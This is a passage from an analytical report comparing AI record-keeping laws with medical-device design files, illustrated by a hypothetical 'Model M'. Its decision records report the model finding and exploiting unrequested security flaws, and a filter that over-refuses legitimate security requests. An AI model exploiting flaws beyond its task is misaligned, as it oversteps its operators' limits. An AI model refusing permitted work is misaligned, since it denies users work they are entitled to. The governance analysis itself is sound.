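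| **Change** | Programming tasks and example refusals, 0.6% of the computing of the first run. Within the plan. |
| **Result outside the plan** | Finds and exploits unreported flaws during ordinary repair work (6 of 20; candidate 4: 0 of 20). |
| **Decision** | Do not release. Full evaluation from 31 August to 25 September, then a new acceptance decision. Candidate 4 stays in service until 30 September, since both known attacks are still within the limit. |
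| **Objection** | J. Okafor, head of post-training: candidate 4 might find the same flaws if someone gave it 200 attempts instead of 20. We may be holding back a better product over a difference that attackers can already get around. |
| **Reply** | L. Brandt, head of risk: that may be true, and if so, the June risk assessment was wrong as well. We will run the 200 attempts on candidate 4 by 4 September. If it succeeds even once, the committee meets again about the version our customers already have. |
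| **Changes to the file** | New row in the risk management file for flaws found without a request. New test added to the change plan. |
| **Signed** | R. Lindqvist, chair of the risk committee, decision, 15:20. L. Brandt, review, 15:35. |

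## Meeting the record-keeping laws that apply to AI developers

Model M's developer chose to set up its file, but the law already requires some of the contents. The model's first training run used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the 10²⁶ threshold that California, New York and the FRONTIER Act bill use for frontier models. All three American texts also count later fine-tuning, so a model first trained with 9.95 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the threshold after an update as small as Model M's in August, which added 0.6 percent.

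None of these laws requires a design history file, but each requires some of the documents that belong in one. Most regulate what a developer publishes more than what records it keeps.

### The AI Act and reasons for design choices

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Some are basic facts about the model, such as its intended tasks, release date and licence. The rest concern how the developer made the model: its training methods, the source and selection of its data, the computing power and energy it used, and its key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also document its evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and changes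 such as fine-tuning.

Of the requirements in these laws, the duty to give reasons comes closest to the purpose of a design history. For Model M, the documentation would have to explain why the team chose 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens, and those reasons come from the small trial runs it did before the large one. But Annex XI doesn't define "key" or require the developer to name who decided or list the options it rejected, and a developer could write all its reasons in the week before release.

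Updating a document can also destroy its history, because people usually replace the old text. If J. Okafor's post-training team rewrote its reasons for the data mixture after the August retraining, the new text might be accurate but omit what the team believed in January. In the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, signatories commit to keeping earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Act sets no such period for the developer itself, but it requires the representative that a non-EU developer must appoint in the EU to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years.

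These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding documents or supplying misleading ones. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

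### The Code's report on each model

A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office before it puts a systemic-risk model on the market. The company describes how it developed the model and how it wants the model to behave, and includes the system prompt. It lists the risks it found, with its estimates of them, and describes its safeguards and their limitations. It also has to justify accepting the remaining risk and explain how it decided to proceed, including any part outsiders played. The AI Office gets all of this without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

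The report must contain the relevant test results and explain how the company ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is too few to reliably show rare failures. Model M's August version complied with one of 473 prohibited requests, and a random sample of five would include that failure only about 1 percent of the time (5 ÷ 473). The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring any example that matters to understanding the risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample too, but the company can only provide one if it saved the replies.

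A signatory has to update the report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, as further training, new tools and serious incidents can. If the company makes the change itself, it has to finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed model. So the August version, which finds and exploits flaws that nobody asked about, would need an updated report before it went on sale. For its most capable models, a company also has to send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Every update needs a changelog, as do changes to the company's framework.

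Under the Code, a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead. It seems right to require the reasons first, because the evaluation software keeps test details for a few weeks, while people's memory of their reasons starts to change as soon as customers react to the model.

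### Records that a developer may compile on request

Measure 10.1 of the Code covers the records a company must have ready in case the AI Office asks for them. They include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. The company must keep these descriptions up to date and retain them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

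The Code's requirements for recording decisions are looser. A signatory must "keep track" of the processes, measures and key decisions in its risk assessment and mitigation, and of its reasons for relying on particular practices. It doesn't have to hold this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. The sentence on the ten-year retention period comes before the part on key decisions, so it isn't clear that any retention period applies to those decisions.

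The Code lets developers compile records on request, and the device rules allow something similar, since a device maker's file can be an index to records kept elsewhere. Gathering the records late does no harm if they were made at the time of the decision. The words "keep track" suggest that they should be, since a company that reconstructs a decision two years later has hardly kept track of it.

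The device rules and the Code differ mainly in what the underlying records must contain. A device maker's review record has to identify the design, the date and the participants, and the maker has to show that it followed a plan. The Code doesn't define a key decision or require a date, name or signature for one. Suppose the AI Office asks in two years why Model M's developer preferred candidate 4 to candidate 3. The developer can send the review record of 28 May, including the objection from L. Brandt, the head of risk. A competitor with no such record could interview whoever still worked there and write a careful two-page account. The AI Office might suspect that the account was new, but it would struggle to identify any wording in Measure 10.1 that the competitor had violated.

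The Code comes closest to the device file in the subjects it covers, and its Model Report records the reasons for a release at about the time of the release. But it doesn't ensure that developers record earlier decisions, such as the choice between candidates or a change to the scoring rule in March, when they make them.

Recital 10 of the Code recognises that companies can't document serious incidents only in retrospect, because by the time they learn of one, the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". The same is true of a decision to release a model. However, the recital concerns only incidents, and it explains the Code's commitments without adding to them.

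The incident rules are much more specific. A signatory must document the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its own response, and analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and the safeguards that failed. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the signatory learns of its model's involvement. Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

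A company can't do that analysis without logs from before the incident. If someone used candidate 4 to attack a hospital in early June, the developer would need to know whether the old filter or the rebuilt one was running that day, which a version list that recorded only the weights would not show.

### California's law and New York's amended one

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to publish information. It applies most heavily to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the results. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer must report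 a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law's retention duty is narrow. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, and must keep the blacked-out information for five years. It has no duty to keep test transcripts, review records or records of the options it rejected. The developer's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the developer doesn't have to record how that review went for any particular model.

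Developers may keep better records than SB 53 requires, for their own protection. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk count as violations. A company accused of making such a statement would want to show what it knew when it published the statement. It therefore has more reason to keep records that support the statement than records that don't.

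New York's RAISE Act was originally much closer to the device rules. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record the specific tests used in each assessment, and their results, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing. It also required them to make these records as and when reasonably possible, and to keep them for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. This version was the only text compared here that expressly required developers to record tests at the time of testing.

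Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and a March 2026 amendment replaced most of its text with provisions modelled on California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer appears to require developers to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. It requires them to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to retain redacted material for five years. Its incident rules are stricter than California's, giving developers 72 hours to report, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

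Dropping the test records was probably a mistake. The evaluation software already holds most of what someone needs to repeat the R1 test, such as the requests, settings and replies, so keeping it takes little extra work. A law can also require a company to keep records without requiring it to publish them, which addresses the better objection that records of cyber and biological tests are dangerous to hold.

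Companies that sell models across the United States may have to follow several more such laws. Illinois had just passed a frontier safety bill when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, turns the frontier-model part of that draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte proposed it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives includes a framework and transparency reports much like California's. Its main addition is a right for outsiders to see the company's records.

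A "large" developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would get access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer had published. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for files that contain working attacks, but they will make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

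The auditor's report would describe any material departure from the framework and the reason for it. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Each day of a violation could cost up to $1 million, so a developer that kept an auditor away from its records for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verification organisation. At least every six months, it would report on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed its own rules. The report would have to describe any material limits the company placed on the organisation's access.

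The bill's longest retention period, which is the time a model is deployed plus five years, covers only the unredacted report of the yearly audit. Very large developers and their verifiers would keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years after the assessment. Developers would also keep anything they had redacted for five years. No clause requires a developer to record its design decisions. If nobody had written down the 28 May review of Model M, even an auditor with full access could have criticised the company's internal controls but couldn't have recovered Brandt's objection.

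Even so, a yearly audit may do more for record-keeping than the Code's request procedure. The AI Office might never ask for a particular company's key decisions, but a developer that expects an auditor every year has a reason to keep its records in order all year, although the bill doesn't specify which records to make.

The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. That would probably displace most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, though a state could argue that a law already in force isn't "new".

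Congress has not passed the bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, and wanted to add language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The July text is therefore a guide to the sponsors' intentions, but its details may have changed. If no version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill.

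### How the laws compare with the device file

The table compares what each text requires a developer to write down, whether or not the developer publishes it. "Partly" means that a summary is enough, that the requirement covers only part of the subject, or that the developer has to describe its general practice instead of what it did for a particular model. The AI Act column lists the requirements for models with systemic risk.

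| Part of the device file | AI Act | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER bill, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and responsibilities | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Requirements that someone can check | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reasons for design choices | Required | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Test methods and results | Required | Required | Partly | Partly | Partly |
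| Design reviews, with dates and names | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Risks linked to their controls | Partly | Required | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Changes and the reasons for them | Partly | Required | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **How long to keep it** (devices: the device's lifetime, and at least two years from release) | No period for the developer; ten years for its EU representative | Ten years for technical records; five for incidents; unclear for key decisions | Five years for redacted material | Five years for redacted material | Deployment plus five years for audit reports; five years for assessment materials and redacted material |

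A company that follows both EU texts has to produce five of the eight parts in full. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't fully require any of them. Design reviews are covered least, since only the Code addresses them, through a vague duty to keep track of key decisions. Design reviews are also the part of Model M's file that nobody could rebuild from the weights, the code and the test results.

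The device retention period comes from ISO 13485, which lets the maker define the device's lifetime. This works well for a pacemaker that stays in a patient for ten years, but frontier models may be on sale for much less time. If Model M's developer withdrew it after two years and treated that as its lifetime, the device rule would let the company destroy the file immediately. The FRONTIER bill would have the company keep the audit reports for seven years, and the Code would have it keep the technical records for ten. But the device rule covers the whole file, while the longer AI periods mostly apply to reports about it.

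The EU's own medical device law is a better template for how long AI developers should keep records. Manufacturers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 years for implants. Counting from the last device makes sense for a product with several versions. Under the Code, the ten years start when the model goes on the market. Because the Code's definition of a model can cover many versions, a developer could argue that records for a version released three years later need to be kept for only seven years.

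### Model M's retention rule

On 2 September, while testers are still examining the August version, Brandt adds a retention rule to Model M's file. She wants one rule for the whole file, because staff who have to work out which law covers each document will sometimes get it wrong.

- **Period.** Keep everything until ten years after the last version goes on sale or five years after the last version is withdrawn, whichever is later. Keep incident records for at least five years from the incident, even if that is longer.
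- **Key decisions.** A decision is key if it changes which weights we release, which safeguards we use, or whether we accept a risk. Record it before acting on it, with the date, the names and any objection.
- **Updates.** Add a new version of a document and keep the old one. Nobody overwrites a reason.
- **Requests from regulators.** We may write a summary for them. The summary carries the date on which we wrote it and links to the original records.

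M. Silva, who read the attack conversations in May, objects to the first item. The R1 replies include working attack code, and Silva would rather delete them after two years and keep only the scores than guard the code for more than ten. Brandt answers that nobody could check the grader's scoring without the replies. They agree to move the replies to offline storage that two people must open together, and to review each year whether any of the code still works. Brandt records the objection and its date below the rule.

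## Checking that the file is complete and honest

L. Brandt's retention rule will preserve Model M's file for at least ten years, but the file could still be misleading. Somebody has to compare the records with what happened. FDA inspectors do this for medical devices, and they have worked from new instructions since 2 February 2026.

### How an FDA inspector works through the file

Under the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), inspectors start with a risk to patients or users. They read injury reports, recalls and complaints before the visit, and the company's risk management file during it. Then they pick the records that should show whether the company is controlling that risk. The FDA (2026) said at a town hall in April that inspectors choose these records based on risk and experience rather than by statistical sampling.

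Suppose the maker of the "portable" device changes its battery and users start reporting burns. An inspector could look up overheating in the risk file, see that the company relies on a temperature cut-off, and ask for the test showing that it works with the new battery. The test record should link to the requirement being tested, the review of the battery change and the signed approval. If the only test on file used the old battery, the inspector has found a gap without knowing much about batteries.

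A company's first inspection covers at least 22 parts of its quality system, seven of which concern design, according to law firm King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026). Most later inspections need to cover only one part from each of six areas, so an inspector could read the design reviews and never open the validation records.

Inspectors can't demand design records for a product that exists only in the laboratory. Their authority starts when the company sells the device, applies to the FDA or submits plans for a clinical study to an ethics board. An AI rule with the same limit might never cover a model that its developer used only internally.

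The FDA tells inspectors not to cite a design for being unsafe or ineffective, but they can cite a company for having inadequate procedures or not following them. A clean inspection is therefore evidence about the process, and a well-documented bad decision could pass inspection.

### What can follow a citation

The inspector lists the faults on a form called an FDA 483, and the company has 15 business days to reply with its corrections. The FDA then classifies the inspection as calling for no action, voluntary action or official action. Official action often means a warning letter, which the agency publishes. If the faults continue, the FDA can go to court to seize devices or stop their distribution, and it can prosecute individuals. It can fine a company that broke the rules significantly or knowingly, or put public health at risk. It can also withhold approval of a new high-risk device.

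When a company repeatedly falls back into violations, the FDA can request a yearly audit by an outside expert for up to two years. The chief executive has to certify that they personally read the expert's report. AI companies could adopt the same practice at little expense, and it would make it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance later.

The FDA's *Technological Medical Advancements LLC MARCS-CMS 712715* (2025) is a warning letter to a Florida company that sells therapeutic lasers. In April 2025 inspectors asked for the design history files of two models. The company claimed that the records existed but couldn't get them from the contractor that had designed the lasers. Someone had increased the lasers' power, and the inspectors found no sign that anyone had assessed the risk or considered whether the change needed a new application to the FDA.

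Some design records the company sent in May lacked the design inputs, so the FDA couldn't tell whether the lasers met their requirements. The records also lacked reviews for some phases and any record of the changes. Inspections had already produced 13 written observations in 2020 and 14 in 2021, and the company had opened no corrective actions in response. Repeated citations over five years had not produced a complete file, so inspections alone are not enough when a company is willing to ignore them.

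### How a file fails and how it shows

The simplest way to check whether someone wrote the records after the work is to ask for them at short notice. If a manufacturer keeps its records at another site, the FDA expects to see them by the next working day or two. A company that needs a month may be searching for its records or writing them. Version histories help to tell which. If a review dated 28 May first appears in the document system in September, or someone saved twelve weekly notes in one afternoon, the auditor should ask why. A test plan saved after the first results is a worse sign. A late record can still be honest if it carries the date it was written.

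Copied text and numbers are another sign that records may be false. In reports from Mid-Link, a Chinese testing laboratory, the FDA found identical or nearly identical results for cell-toxicity tests run on different dates, and identical sets of body weights for different groups of guinea pigs. The FDA concluded that the laboratory had copied results or submitted data that were otherwise false or invalid, and in February 2025 it rejected all the laboratory's study data until Mid-Link fixed the problem. Identical replies from two runs of an AI model could be equally suspicious, but a model can give the same reply every time if its settings remove the randomness, so the auditor has to check the settings first.

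A design file can contain a signature from someone who didn't properly review the evidence. In a warning letter reposted by Ofni Systems, the FDA noted that the maker of the Lady Comp, a fertility monitor, completed its design review on 16 June 2008, finished qualifying the software on 17 October, and held no review afterwards. Whoever approved the design in June can't have considered the final qualification results. Checking the order of the dates is enough to find this fault. Access logs can also show when the evidence existed but the person who signed never opened it.

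**A procedure can be complete on paper but not followed.** Curewave Lasers' procedure required staff to record design outputs on a particular form and the project manager to update the design history file at regular reviews. But the FDA (2019) found that the company hadn't documented any design outputs for its Medicore device, which an auditor who read only the procedure would have missed.

FDA inspectors found a more serious gap in September 2015 at Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder was later convicted of fraud. They reported that Theranos had not validated the design of its small blood-collection tubes under actual or simulated conditions of use, a failure that better paperwork could not fix.

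**The decision that mattered is missing.** This is the hardest fault to see, because everything else in the file may be accurate. To look for it, the auditor starts with a change in the product, such as the extra power in the Florida lasers, and asks for the record of that decision. Starting with the file would turn up only the decisions that people chose to write down.

### The dispute over candour

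The 2026 rule opened device makers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews to FDA inspectors. King & Spalding explains that these records had been exempt because a company would audit less thoroughly or write less down if it knew its audit report would show the FDA its shortcomings. Many companies objected to losing the exemption, some of them for this reason.

In the preamble to its 2024 rule, the FDA cited the small burden and other regulators' access to the reports. It also pointed out that its own inspectors had long had access to the complaints and defect data behind the management reviews, and to the corrective actions that followed an audit. It called strong internal audits fundamental to a "culture of quality".

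The FDA's best argument is about corrective actions. Inspectors could already see the fix if a company found a problem and corrected it, so the exemption mainly hid problems that the company had found and left alone. Those are the problems a regulator most needs to know about, but they are also the ones a nervous auditor would leave out, so the companies' objection still has some force.

In the FDA's summary of the exchange, neither side offered figures. Some evidence probably exists, because companies in an international audit scheme were showing these reports to outsiders before 2026. Someone could compare their audits with those of companies that kept their reports private. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) leaves open whether companies will now write less.

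The FDA won't read every audit report. It expects to review the audit process at a company's first inspection and before approving a high-risk device. At other times, whether it does so depends on what the inspector is investigating. Keisha Thomas of the FDA said, for example, that if a design fault led to a significant recall, an inspector might check how the company had audited its design work. Reports written before February 2026 are also open to inspection, including those whose authors expected them to stay private.

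The old exemption for internal audits never covered design reviews, so device makers have had to write those reviews knowing that an inspector might read them. An AI developer could start with the same division. Records of decisions, including any objections, would be open to the auditor. The company's own audits of its file could stay private for the first few years, as long as the auditor could see what the company did about each finding.

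### Why staff at AI companies avoid writing things down

An engineer who writes "I don't think this model is safe to release" may later see the sentence in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and one blunt message may do more damage than many routine reports. If the engineer raises the concern aloud instead, both the engineer and a manager who ignores it take much less risk.

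Many companies also set their chat systems to delete messages automatically. In March 2023, in a case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. A company generally has to stop deleting relevant messages once it expects a lawsuit, but a design history needs messages from long before that, when the design decisions were being made.

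Automatic deletion also protects private conversations and leaves less for a thief to steal. An AI developer can let chats be deleted as long as it first records the decisions in them elsewhere. If messages last 30 days, Brandt's rule of recording key decisions before acting on them leaves plenty of margin.

Such a rule won't change much unless somebody checks. Writing down an objection has obvious downsides for the person and the company, while leaving it out has none if nobody looks. Suppose a file should contain 40 key decisions and an auditor picks five at random to trace. If one record is missing, the auditor has a 1 in 8 chance of noticing. If eight are missing, the chance of finding at least one is about 69 percent. A small random check can therefore expose a habit of leaving records out, but it will usually miss a single convenient omission. Choosing the riskiest decisions, as the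 FDA does, makes the auditor more likely to find the gaps that matter most.

### Who could check, and how to protect the file

An employee from another team is the cheapest reviewer and can search the company's systems freely, but has the same employer as the people under review. An outside auditor is more independent but may see only what the company provides. METR's work at Anthropic went further than most outside audits, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in the public version. A regulator can have the strongest powers. If a device maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the law treats its devices as adulterated, whatever their quality.

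It is probably best for an AI developer to check the file internally every few months and have an outsider check it each year, with the outsider free to choose which decisions to trace. Someone with patience and some skill with software can compare dates, logs and signatures without being able to build a frontier model, but judging whether a test was any good takes an expert.

The file needs protection. Model M's file contains training methods that a competitor would want, working attack code, and descriptions of how people got around the filter, so anyone who stole it would have a guide to attacking the product. The R1 replies are already going into offline storage that two people must open together. The developer can put the other sensitive records there too, and have auditors read them on the premises while the system logs every visit. The FDA has confidentiality rules for the records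 it collects, and an AI auditor would need a similar duty.

Without reading a record, outsiders can also check that nobody has altered it. A program can turn any document into a short code called a hash. Changing one comma changes the code, and the code doesn't reveal the text. The developer would send the hash of each new record to an outside body on the day the record is created. Years later, an auditor could compute the hash again and compare the two.

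A matching hash shows that the document existed on that date and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents were true. A company could also deposit two contradictory records and later produce the more convenient one. Numbering every record would prevent this, provided that the auditor asks for any missing record.

### Five checks on Model M's file

On 10 September an outside auditor, T. Mensah, spends eight hours on Model M's file. She chooses that morning which records to examine, so nobody can prepare them in advance.

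| Audit record, 10 September | What Mensah does | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow one change** (2 hours) | Traces the June rebuild of the filter from the 4 June attack to the release decision. | The team repeated the attack. It didn't repeat R2, the test on legitimate security requests, with the new filter. |
| **Put the dates in order** (1 hour) | Compares the version history of the June test plan with the test log. | Someone saved the plan for 61 tries on 9 June. The first try was on 12 June. No fault. |
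| **Rebuild one result** (2 hours) | Looks for unofficial runs of candidate 4's R1 test in May, then grades the 473 saved replies again. | No unofficial runs. The score is correct. |
| **Start outside the file** (1½ hours) | Picks three large changes from the training logs and asks for the reasons. | Two have records. The third, more programming data from 21 March, has none. The team discussed it in a chat that deleted itself after 30 days. |
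| **Check that people read and acted on it** (1½ hours) | Checks who opened the evidence before the 18 June vote, and whether Brandt kept her promise of 28 August to test candidate 4 another 200 times. | Four of the five committee members opened the test results. One opened only the summary. The 200 attempts took place by 3 September, with no successes. |

To rebuild the R1 result, Mensah has to match each reply to the exact model and request that produced it, because the score can't be checked otherwise. The FDA (2024) found a testing laboratory whose study director couldn't make the equivalent match between raw readings and the samples they came from.

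She also can't read all 473 replies in two hours. If the original grader had missed five failures, reading 60 replies at random would give her only about an even chance of finding any of them. So she has a different AI model grade all the replies, then reads every reply on which the two graders disagree and another 60 at random, in case both graders made the same mistake.

An engineer remembers why the team added the programming data in March. Mensah asks him to write down the reason, date it 10 September and mark it "from memory". The committee member who opened only the summary tells her that Brandt had explained the results by phone. That may be true, but there is no note of the call. Mensah records both the member's account and the lack of a note.

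J. Okafor's team runs the missing R2 test on 11 September, using the same requests as in May. With the new filter, candidate 4 helps with 94 percent of them, down from 96 and below the required minimum of 95. It has probably been failing the requirement since June. Customers complained about the refusals in July, but their complaints went to the sales team, which didn't know the file existed.

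## Judging whether design files have made devices safer

T. Mensah's audit showed that candidate 4 had probably been refusing too many legitimate security requests since June. The file helped her find the fault, but it hadn't stopped the team from releasing the new filter. US device makers have kept design files since 1997, which should be long enough to show whether the files prevent faults or mostly help people trace them afterwards, but there is little evidence either way.

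### The recall study behind the 1996 rule

The 44 percent figure behind the rule is the share of quality problems attributed to design faults in the FDA's review of device recalls from October 1983 to September 1989. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), these faults "may have been prevented by adequate design controls". A study of software-related recalls up to 1991 attributed a larger share of failures, over 90 percent, to design errors, usually because the maker hadn't validated the software before routine production.

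The FDA's summary doesn't explain how the reviewers chose a cause for each problem. They worked backwards from devices that had already failed, and a fault often looks easier to prevent once someone has found it. The 44 percent figure also isn't based on a comparison of companies that already controlled their design work with companies that didn't. It is closer to an upper limit on the share of problems that design controls could prevent than to an estimate of their actual effect.

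The agency still relies on the figure. Tartal cites it in the training slides for the 2026 rule, along with a recall report whose data end in 2012.

### The forecast of deaths avoided

To predict the rule's benefits, the FDA's contractor, Eastern Research Group, started with 164 deaths in 1991 that it attributed to failures of Class II and III devices. The database of injury reports had no code for design faults. So the contractor borrowed a share from recalls between 1988 and 1991, 30 percent of which the FDA blamed on inadequate design controls. A panel of engineers and regulatory specialists then looked at 100 design-related recalls, chosen at random, and judged that proper controls would have prevented about 73 percent of them. That gives:

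164 × 0.30 × 0.73 ≈ 36 deaths avoided a year

Allowing for unreported deaths raised the estimate to 43. A separate method, which linked deaths to recalls of the same device at around the same time, gave 44. The forecast for serious injuries was 484 to 677 fewer a year.

Two of the three numbers in this multiplication are uncertain. Design faults may cause a larger or smaller share of deaths than of recalls, and the 73 percent is an opinion about events that never happened. Using the older figure of 44 percent instead of 30 would have raised the first estimate to 53 deaths.

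The contractor estimated the added cost to industry at $81.9 million a year, including $57.5 million for design controls. GAO's *Medical Devices Current Good Manufacturing Practice Final Rule and Quality System Regulation* (1996), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the FDA valued each life at $5 million. At that value, the deaths avoided would be worth $180 million to $220 million a year, more than twice the cost.

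Testing made up most of the cost of design controls. Verification and validation accounted for $45.6 million of the $57.5 million total, while design reviews, change procedures and planning together came to $11.4 million. A company that kept the paperwork and skipped the tests would save most of the money but have little reason to expect the forecast benefits.

These figures were all predictions, and nobody seems to have published a study comparing them with what happened. The FDA had an obvious opportunity to do so in 2024, when it analysed the economic effects of replacing the rule. In that analysis, it credited the old requirements with "ensuring that manufacturers of medical devices meet the applicable quality system requirements", which concerns compliance rather than injuries.

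### Recalls since design controls took effect

Design faults continued to cause recalls. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report FY2003 to FY2012* lists design, software and faulty materials or components as the most frequent causes. For fiscal years 2010 to 2012, it attributes 429 recalls to software design and 425 to other device design. Together these made up about 36 percent of the recalls that the agency sorted into broad categories.

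*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other devices that the FDA had cleared because they resembled existing ones. Software design and device design caused half of the AI recalls and about 22 percent of the others. The difference doesn't mean AI developers design badly, because a product that is mostly software has few other ways to fail.

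| Recalls | Counted by | Share blamed on design |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983–September 1989 | FDA, by quality problem | 44% |
| 1988–1991 | FDA, by recall | 30% |
| Fiscal years 2010–2012 | FDA, one cause per recall | 36% |
| AI devices cleared from 1997 to March 2024 | Chen and colleagues | 50% |
| Other devices in the same study | Chen and colleagues | 22% |

The categories changed between studies, so the first three rows are not reliable evidence of a trend. Recent FDA data list only one cause for each recall, even if a weak design, a poor test and a careless supplier all contributed. According to Chen and colleagues, the manufacturer does most of the analysis and the FDA checks that it makes sense. For 23 percent of the AI recalls, the listed cause was still "under investigation by firm".

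The cause assigned to a recall also depends on who classifies it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 113 recalls of 40 AI devices and attributed 75 percent to software issues. Chen and colleagues found software causes in 46 percent, using a different sample and the FDA's cause codes.

### Why counting recalls can't settle the question

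Even a consistent share would be hard to interpret. Suppose design faults cause 44 of 100 recalls. If design controls then halve those to 22, while better factories cut the other 56 to 19, design's share rises from 44 to 54 percent even though the design controls worked.

Recall totals are also hard to interpret, because makers sell more devices than they used to and report more of their problems. Recalls rose by 97 percent between fiscal years 2003 and 2012, from 604 to 1,190. The FDA attributes most of the rise to increased reporting by companies that its inspectors had cited for poor reporting and by makers of radiology equipment, which was getting attention from the press. Without these two groups, the rise was 27 percent. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* found that design and production problems caused almost three quarters of recalls from 1983 to 1988. But the yearly number jumped from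 under 200 to around 300 after 1985, and GAO couldn't tell whether new reporting rules, more complex devices or closer surveillance explained the increase.

There is no comparison group of similar devices whose makers didn't have to follow design controls, because the rule took effect for nearly all Class II and III devices at once. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, come close to testing one part of the file. They followed 903 AI devices, of which companies recalled 43, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for devices with one. The gap narrowed after the researchers allowed for other differences. For a typical device in its first year, the rates were then 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent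 with one, and the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapping. The makers of nearly all these devices had to keep design files, so the study can't show what happens without the files.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Rogers (2025) found evidence that more regulation does not always make devices safer. He compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it did not move. After moves from Class II to Class I, reports of hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 percent a year. He argues that companies took more care because they had lost a legal defence that came with FDA clearance and were easier to sue. A later round of deregulation in 2015, when that defence had already gone, made no detectable difference to safety.

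The safety results for devices moved from Class III to Class II were unclear. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, describes them as "somewhat noisy", with "mixed signs".

Rogers's study is still a poor test of design files. His data include changes made before 1997, when there were no design controls to remove, and a device that moves from Class III to Class II is still subject to design controls. He measured the combined effect of changing several rules, of which premarket review was probably the most important. The devices were also established types with well-known ways of failing, unlike a new frontier model.

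### The Philips foam recall

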